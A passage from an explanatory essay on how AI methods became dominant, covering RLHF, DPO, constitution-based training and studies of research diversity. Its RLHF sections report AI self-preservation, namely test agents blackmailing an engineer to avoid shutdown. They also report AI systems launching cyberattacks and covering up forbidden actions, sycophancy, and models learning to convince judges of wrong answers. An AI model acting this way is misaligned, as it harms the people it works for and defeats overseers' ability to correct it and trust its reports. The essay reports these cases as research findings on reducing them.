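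Whether Frankle has won depends largely on what counts as "transformer-like". If a few attention layers are enough, all 11 models in Tan and colleagues' list qualify and he has clearly won. If most layers must use attention, Qwen3.8 does not qualify, and the answer depends on closed models whose designs outsiders cannot inspect. Rush noticed a similar problem in 2022, when Potts asked whether a diffusion model built largely from transformer parts would count.

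Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors and later a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, said in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and was cutting back his work on them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) that Shazeer, another of the inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. His new job suggests that OpenAI thinks the best architecture is still undecided, although it would also benefit from a better transformer.

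### What the hybrids have left unchanged

The spread of hybrids shows that lock-in to full attention was fairly weak. MiniMax changed its design twice in about a year and a half, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues got the training needed for such a change down to a small fraction of pre-training. Laboratories could make these changes because a recurrent layer takes in the same lists of numbers as an attention layer and produces lists of the same size, so the layers around it can stay as they are.

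The hybrids look more like a dominant method absorbing its rivals than a change of method. Recurrent networks returned as components of a transformer, and some of them began with weights copied from one. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* still described attention as the mechanism underlying the AI boom. Absorption may be only a stage, however. In speech recognition, deep networks first replaced one part of the hidden Markov model, and later recognisers dropped the hidden Markov model altogether. The equivalent here would be a leading language model without attention layers, and none of the 11 open models comes close to that.

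Hybrids are also developed in mostly the same way as standard transformers. Developers still train them to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, run them on graphics chips or similar processors, and expect better results from more data and computing. Tan and colleagues surveyed only models that write one token after another, so they could not have found an exception to next-token prediction.

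The main challenge to next-token training comes from research on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop, usually from video. Yann LeCun, who defended convolutional networks when they were unpopular, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to work on world models. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system that only predicts words cannot plan reliably because it has no model of what its actions will cause. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, co-founded World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes.

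In LeCun's design, one network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for a missing or later part from the lists for the rest. Because the design predicts these lists instead of pixels, the encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Training must also stop the encoder from leaving out everything, because if it gave the same list for every video, the predictions would always be correct but would contain no information about the video.

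World models have produced good results on video and in some robot experiments, but they have not matched language models at writing, programming or mathematics. Their supporters reply that language models have a natural advantage at those tasks. Like Bourlard's argument about error rates, this reply could be used equally well to defend a bad idea. A fairer test would be whether a robot can plan its way through an unfamiliar building. World models also depart less from current practice than the rivalry suggests. V-JEPA, the video model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2024, used transformers for both the encoder and the predictor.

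## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict the next token often fails to do what its user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments instead. This was a reasonable prediction, because lists of assignments do occur on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects much of this behaviour. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get a higher score, or reward, and RLHF uses it to train a model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF as a contribution to AI safety, and within about five years it had become the standard way to turn a language model into a product.

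### From comparisons to rewards

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a consistent score, so RLHF starts with comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number r, so that the numbers predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

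The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a probability. If answers A and B have the same reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. The chance is 73 percent if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

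The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward. For each comparison, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice. This probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to all of them would not change it. After training, the reward model can score more answers than people have time to read.

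### The objective and its solution

The language model then learns to get high rewards while staying close to its starting point. For a prompt x and answers y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. The number β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange texts unlike any that the reward model has learned to judge.

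The best possible model has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The better answer gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the other gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each weight by the total of 4.19 gives probabilities of 88 percent and 12 percent. The objective is then 0.72, compared with 0.50 if the model stays at 50–50 and 0.65 if it always gives the better answer. Reducing β to 0.1 would raise the better answer's probability to more than 99.99 percent.

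The same formula shows how much damage an error in the reward model can do. Suppose the starting model gives one strange answer 0.1 percent of the time, and every answer deserves a reward of 0. If the reward model mistakenly assigns the strange answer a reward of 5, its probability rises to 96 percent when β is 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every text the model could generate, so reinforcement learning approximates the solution instead. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers slightly more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update to keep training stable.

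### From backflips to ChatGPT

People had experimented with learning from human ratings for years, but only on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind reduced the amount of human feedback needed, which made the method practical for deep networks. They wanted to address a safety problem. Nobody can write down an exact reward for a task such as cleaning a table, and a system that maximises a rough version may get a high score without doing what people want.

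In the experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, which took three to five seconds. After 700 comparisons, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks without access to the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On Atari games, the program usually did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, even with 5,500 comparisons, and it never got past the first level of Qbert. But 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 spent on computing for the same experiment.

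OpenAI then applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. In 61 percent of cases, people preferred the model's summaries to the ones the posts' writers had supplied. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries. The team could not afford to test whether spending the same hours writing good summaries for the model to imitate would have improved it as much, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of human effort.

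The next step was a general assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 of them. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings, then used PPO to train the model against it.

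The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, though training it had taken less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a safety method may never be used if it makes a model worse at other things, an effect they called an "alignment tax". RLHF lowered some scores on standard language tests, but mixing in ordinary next-token training recovered most of the loss.

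In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way, but on conversations. By a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months. Other companies soon adopted the training method.

By then RLHF was serving a different purpose from the one that had motivated it. During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. The model followed most instructions even when the result could be harmful, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be as biased as possible. The first commercial use of RLHF mainly made a model better at following instructions, which customers wanted but is only part of making a model safe.

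### Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and debate

RLHF overshadowed several other ideas for getting machines to do what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, infers a person's reward function from watching them do a task. Its main weakness, as Christiano and colleagues noted, is that someone must be able to demonstrate the task. For example, people can easily recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, but few could control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one.

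In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A machine that is unsure what somebody wants has a reason to ask questions, watch what the person does and accept correction. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences. This simplification made the problem practical, but it lost much of what had attracted safety researchers to assistance games, because a standard reward model outputs one number with no measure of its uncertainty.

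Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a person who could not have checked either answer unaided. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Christiano worked on both RLHF and debate, and Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block for debate and similar proposals, so at least some researchers did not see the two as rivals.

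These ideas did not work well enough in 2022 to produce anything like ChatGPT. The models of 2018 could not hold an argument in ordinary language, so Irving and his colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. Solving an assistance game means planning for everything a person might want, and it was only in 2025 that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, then, choosing RLHF over these methods was not a mistake at the time.

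Crowding out is more plausible after 2022, when models could argue fluently but the companies that owned them had products to improve. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Those who had followed a debate between two models with access to the story answered 88 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent for people without this help. The result was promising for a method that had received little testing in six years, but debate is still far from being a training method that a company could use.

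### Why companies kept using it

After ChatGPT succeeded, every competitor had a working method to copy, which was much less risky than developing another. Starting also became easier. OpenAI had published its summary comparisons, and in 2022 Anthropic published a larger set about helpful and harmless answers. Free software, such as Hugging Face's TRL library, handled the reinforcement learning. As in Arthur's model, each group that used the method left data and tools that made the method more attractive to the next group.

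Rankings by human vote further strengthened RLHF's position. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere started in 2023, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the same formula that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, so a company that trained its model on people's preferences was training it for almost exactly what the ranking measured. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released. A method that made a model more cautious or more accurate, but no more pleasant to read, would have gained little from such a ranking.

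### Over-optimisation, flattery and answers that people cannot judge

A reward model only estimates what people want, and training too hard against it makes the results worse. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training several models against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asking people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

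The KL penalty is one way to limit over-optimisation, and collecting new comparisons during training is another. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Comparing clips throughout training prevented this. Over-optimisation also happens outside RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues found that it set in sooner, and at a lower quality, when they maximised ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human one, than when they maximised their learned reward model.

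Flattery is harder to fix because the reward model may be predicting people's choices correctly. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants and found that they often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, and praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. In a dataset of people's choices between answers, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they chose, so a more accurate reward model would learn this preference better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

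In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults in models, including flattery and deception. The best methods reduced each fault significantly, also worked on larger models, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault after they have identified it and built a benchmark for it, but we can infer little from it about faults that nobody has noticed.

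The most basic limit of RLHF is that people must be able to tell which answer is better. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. They accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs. The time limit made them easier to fool than a careful expert, but companies pay for comparisons by the hour, so they also have a reason to limit the time spent on each one.

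The usual response to RLHF's most serious weakness, the limits of its human judges, is to help the judges. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and so on, so that a person could judge one step without reading the book. Debate, one of the methods RLHF overshadowed, is another way to help judges, so this weakness is a reason to develop it.

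### Direct preference optimisation and AI feedback

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best model to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, the model went from 50–50 to 88–12. Using those probabilities, 0.5 × (log(0.88 / 0.5) − log(0.12 / 0.5)) is about 1, the original difference in reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the model's own probabilities into the sigmoid and adjusts the model directly until it predicts people's choices.

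Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better at summaries and short dialogues, on models with up to six billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it much simpler to program and more stable. But DPO is a variant of RLHF rather than an alternative to it, since it uses the same comparisons, sigmoid and objective. It also normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the arrangement that led to the endless rallies in Pong.

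AI feedback instead changes the source of the comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic had a language model compare pairs of answers according to a short list of written principles, called a "constitution", and trained a reward model partly on those comparisons. This is much cheaper than paying people, and outsiders can read the principles, whereas the standards of 40 contractors are hard to reconstruct. This method is also a variant of RLHF, because everything after the comparisons stays the same.

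Anthropic's constitution has since grown from a list into a document of about 20,000 words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised learning, where the model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning.

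### Automatically checked answers

For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

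Rewarding a model when a program confirms its answer is an alternative to RLHF. It needs neither human comparisons nor a model of human preferences, and a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. But it works only where a program can check the result, which excludes most advice, explanation and conversation. DeepSeek also used reward models for such requests when training its finished model, R1. The program's check can also be faulty, so a model may learn to pass it without solving the problem, much as it can learn to score well with a reward model without giving better answers.

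Automatic checks replaced human feedback in much of the training for mathematics and programming, and RLHF is less central than it was in 2023. This shift also created a new problem for RLHF, because models that can program and use tools work as agents, taking many actions on their own, while companies had collected most of their human comparisons from conversations.

### Training on reasons and documents

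Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional tests, a model acting as a company's agent learned that it would be shut down and found embarrassing information about an engineer. It sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training. The great majority of that training used standard RLHF data from chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

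They tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4, one of these models, and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas:

| Additional training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | 30 | 3 |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 | 1 |
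| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 | about 1 |

The advice examples were by far the most efficient training data, although they least resembled the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. A model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than models trained on imitations of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution, and misbehaviour rose back to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out this step.

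They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, just as models are trained on web pages in pretraining. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Unlike RLHF, this training involves no comparisons or reward. But Anthropic uses it before reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training".

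OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

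In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic's follow-up training used tasks that taught harmlessness, while OpenAI's taught reasoning. OpenAI's result is more relevant to whether good behaviour survives a long period of training on something else, which is the harder test for a developer.

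Claude models still sometimes misbehaved at the end of 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of models, wants to predict how training will shape their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' results show why this is hard from test scores alone. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on imitations of the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very unlike the test, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

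In 2026 RLHF is one stage among several at Anthropic, which trains its models on documents, then on examples, then by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the reward at any leading company still comes from human comparisons. Even within Anthropic, preference models are trusted somewhat less than they were. When Kutasov and colleagues used the company's RLHF preference model to select examples of good behaviour for agents, the results were worse than when they simply asked a language model to pick the examples in which the AI had behaved well.

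## Has AI research narrowed, and were the losing methods worse?

The histories of individual methods explain how each became dominant, but not whether AI research as a whole has become less varied. Several groups have tried to find out by counting papers, topics and datasets. Others have retested older methods with modern tuning or computing power to see whether they were worse than the methods that replaced them.

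### A measure of diversity

Klinger and colleagues studied arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, and 94 percent of those AI papers dated from after 2012. A program then sorted their text into more than 550 topics by finding words that tend to occur together.

They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly the work is spread over the topics. Weitzman's measure depends only on how different the topics are from each other, not on how many papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the work by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

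Suppose a field has three topics. Image recognition and language are close together, at a distance of 0.2, and logic is at a distance of 0.9 from both. The field grows tenfold:

| Topic | Papers in the first year | Papers in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 400 (40 percent) | 4,800 (48 percent) |
| Language | 400 (40 percent) | 4,800 (48 percent) |
| Logic | 200 (20 percent) | 400 (4 percent) |

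In the first year the measure is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 2 × (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.176. In the last year it is 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.2 + 2 × (0.48 × 0.04 × 0.9) = 0.081. Diversity falls by more than half, although researchers publish twice as many papers on logic. Weitzman's measure stays the same, because all three topics still exist.

On the real data, balance and the Rao–Stirling measure rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure levelled off earlier. Some checks using other ways of sorting papers showed a slight decline at the end. So deep learning at first made AI research more varied as people applied it to new areas, but the increase had stopped by 2020. The study is better evidence that variety stopped growing than that it shrank, though people often cite it as proof that AI research has narrowed. Klinger and colleagues also warn that measures based on shares may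 underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field.

Topics can also multiply while methods become fewer, because papers on medical scans and on self-driving cars count as two topics even if both use the same neural network. There was some sign of this in the data, where topics related to symbolic AI became less prominent, and so, to a lesser extent, did statistical methods other than deep learning.

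Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other institutions. In equal samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Only five of the 18 versions of this calculation showed clearly lower diversity for companies. The least diverse organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. Companies accounted for only about a tenth of the work, but papers involving them averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and were still cited more after adjustment for topic and year.

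### Rivals that stopped growing

Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches, to estimate how many papers on each appeared over time. Until about 2012, the most popular approach kept changing. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, then support vector machines, then a more flexible kind of Bayesian model. In 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while the number on the other methods stayed roughly level.

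Koch and Peterson treat level output as a loss of relevance because the field was growing so fast. Conference figures illustrate how large this effect can be. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about 19 times as many in 2025. A method with 20 papers there in both years would have seen its share drop from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.

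When a method's share of research shrinks, it gets fewer sympathetic reviewers, fewer jobs and less attention from chipmakers. But if people still publish as many papers on it as before, somebody can still teach it, and its software still works. The rivals of deep learning were therefore much better off in 2018 than neural networks had been in the United States in 1970, when research on them had nearly stopped. Keyword counts can hide a decline, however, because a biologist who uses a support vector machine to sort samples may mention it without doing anything to improve it.

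### Computer science since 2017

In the largest and most recent count, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally researchers' attention was divided among these keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a single keyword accounts for almost everything. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, even through the deep learning boom of 2012, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to more than 55 percent, while the shares of computer systems and theory fell.

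These figures are good evidence that AI is crowding out other kinds of computer science, but weaker evidence that AI itself has narrowed. A discipline becomes more concentrated whenever its largest part grows, even if that part is as varied as ever. Lu and colleagues found that new ideas appeared at a higher rate in AI than in the rest of computer science. Some of the latest increase might also come from people using the same words because language models helped write their abstracts, though this can't explain a rise that began in 2017.

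Lu and colleagues counted ideas by looking for nouns that appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The number of these nouns grew after each breakthrough and then fell, slightly in the years after AlexNet and severely in the years after the transformer. If nouns track ideas, this is an absolute loss of variety, which is more serious than a falling share. They also see the start of a decline after the arrival of large language models, but say the period is too short for a firm conclusion. Nouns are only a rough guide to ideas, since an old technique with a new name counts as a new idea and, eventually, as a lost one.

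They also followed researchers from year to year and found 918,862 changes of subfield, 54 percent of them into AI. AI publishes about half of all the papers, so that share isn't surprising by itself. Its net gain of researchers in every year of the study is more telling. The researchers most likely to move were fairly well established, at about the 82nd percentile for number of papers, and were leaving the work that had made their reputations.

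### Datasets and reviewers

Benchmarks have become more concentrated too. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch describes a study he did with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster. They looked at about 130 research communities, each working on one task, such as recognising faces, and found that these communities had used fewer and fewer datasets since 2015. Researchers kept making new datasets for their own tasks but often preferred well-known ones from other tasks, perhaps because reviewers would recognise them. Datasets from only about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all use. Language researchers made more of their own datasets and borrowed less than others. Koch stresses that they measured only the risk that researchers tune their methods to a few unrepresentative datasets, and did not test whether this had distorted results.

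Peer review may also favour the dominant method. *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2020) examined 12,364 AI manuscripts, mostly from 2007 to 2017. Words related to neural networks and machine learning were associated with acceptance, while words related to logic, symbolic processing and knowledge-based systems were associated with rejection. In 2000, by contrast, the organisers of NIPS had reported that "neural networks" in a title was associated with rejection.

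As with the NIPS remark, the correlation doesn't prove prejudice. The reviewers' decisions were unavailable for most of the manuscripts, so a paper counted as accepted if it later appeared at one of the major conferences and as probably rejected if it didn't. A logic paper sent to a specialist conference would probably have counted as a rejection. This may matter a great deal, because 36 percent of the preprints filed under machine learning counted as accepted, compared with 10 percent of those filed under AI, where symbolic work is more common. Accepted papers also resembled each other more than rejected ones did, but acceptance explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how similar their introductions were.

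Lu and colleagues used a simulation to show how a sensible reviewing rule could narrow a field. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, five of 100 scientists submit ten times as many papers as the others, so they also do much of the reviewing. Because they favour work like their own, the accepted papers cluster around their tastes. The model is deliberately simple, and Lu and colleagues offer it only to show that such a rule can have this effect.

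### Re-testing the losers

If the losing methods were worse, narrowing may have done little harm, but published scores are a poor guide to whether they were. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that established methods across AI have had years of tuning and new ones haven't, much as Bourlard complained about speech recognition. Comparisons can also favor the new method, when its inventors tune it for months and run the old one with whatever settings they find.

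Three studies from 2019 to 2023 gave older methods a fairer test. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as suggesting what similar customers had chosen, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

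A year later, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim published *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers, so that a computer can find, for example, other pictures of the same kind of bird. Recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods about ten years old. Musgrave and his colleagues found that some of these papers had compared a new method on a better network with an old method on a worse one, and that some had tuned their method on the test images. When they gave every method the same network and an equally thorough search for good settings, most of the improvement disappeared.

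The third study concerned a much larger change, the shift from convolutional networks to transformers, which led the main image benchmarks by 2022. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this shift as a second wave of unification, after the one in which deep learning displaced other methods, and suggest that path dependence might explain part of the transformer's lead. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. The best one classified 90.4 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly on its first guess, about as good as the published results for transformers with similar computing budgets. Much of the transformer's advantage on images had apparently come from the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

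Later comparisons are less favourable to the older methods. Boosted decision trees beat neural networks for years on tables of mixed data, such as customer records. Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux confirmed this in 2022 after extensively tuning both. But in 2025 Nick Erickson and colleagues found with TabArena, a benchmark they keep up to date, that neural networks had caught up when given more tuning time and allowed to combine several models. Networks trained in advance on many other tables did best on small datasets.

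So some of the losing methods were as good as the winners, but only in two kinds of comparison. The first was between convolutional networks and transformers, which are both deep networks, suit the same chips and had received heavy investment from companies. The second was on recommendation and tabular data, where deep learning never had a large lead. These studies include no case of a method from outside deep learning becoming competitive again at recognising objects or writing text. The evidence is also somewhat selective, because researchers have less reason to publish a re-test in which the old method loses again.

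Equal tuning and computing power also don't make a re-test fair. The convolutional networks that Smith and his colleagues trained included many improvements that other people had made since 2012. Nobody made as many improvements to support vector machines in those years, and a re-test can't show how well they would work now if people had.

### Would another method have done as well with the same money?

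In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of AI to how its researchers work: they share data and code that anyone can run immediately, and they compete on public benchmarks. In the decades before deep learning, researchers in such contests had used a variety of methods to go from poor to near-human performance on tasks involving faces, fingerprints, voices and text. After 2012, companies spent billions on salaries and computing for deep learning. If they had spent as much on other kinds of machine learning, he argues, those would have improved in a similar way.

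Donoho adds that other designs, which are easier to explain mathematically and need much less computation, are now known to match AlexNet's 2012 result. If someone had entered one of them in that year's contest, it might have attracted the investment that AlexNet did and led to a similarly long line of improved successors. This resembles Arthur's first model, in which an early lead decides the winner between two equally good technologies.

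Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built in what they knew, which helped at first but later held them back. As computing got cheaper, methods based on search and learning overtook theirs. Sutton called the lesson bitter because people like to see their own understanding in the machine.

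Donoho and Sutton disagree about how much investment can improve a method. If almost any reasonable method improves with investment, the field's choice of deep learning in 2012 was partly luck. If only a few methods keep improving as computing power grows, researchers would eventually have found one of them, and the other methods would have faded regardless of funding. Expert systems are the best historical test, because they became harder to change as they grew despite heavy investment in the 1980s. Deep learning's rivals also gained less than it did from graphics chips and large datasets.

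This favours Sutton on hand-written rules versus learning. Donoho has a better case when both methods learn from data and can use the same chips, and the result for convolutional networks supports him. His claim about AlexNet is harder to judge. A design that matches AlexNet matches only the starting point of ten years of improvement, and nobody has spent the money to see how much it could be improved. Nobody seems to have known of such a design in 2012 either, so choosing AlexNet was not a mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

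Sutton's argument also applies to whichever method is dominant today. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that language models could become an example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on text that people wrote and might lose to systems that learn from their own experience.

Koch and Peterson make a different case for concentration. They observe that AI made its most dramatic progress after outside funders and companies had narrowed it to tasks with a clear score. This challenges the belief that science needs researchers who are free to explore. From another science, they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded on a problem that biologists had already turned into a regular contest. But they note that AlphaFold brought biologists no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

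The productive years after 2012 also drew on neural networks, an idea that earlier concentration had nearly eliminated. A minority of researchers had kept working on them while most preferred other methods. Lotfi and colleagues give a similar account of attention, which came from machine translation, where language researchers had kept their own conferences and standards for decades. Attention later became part of AlphaFold. Concentration is a good way to develop an existing idea, but it depends on a supply of ideas to develop.

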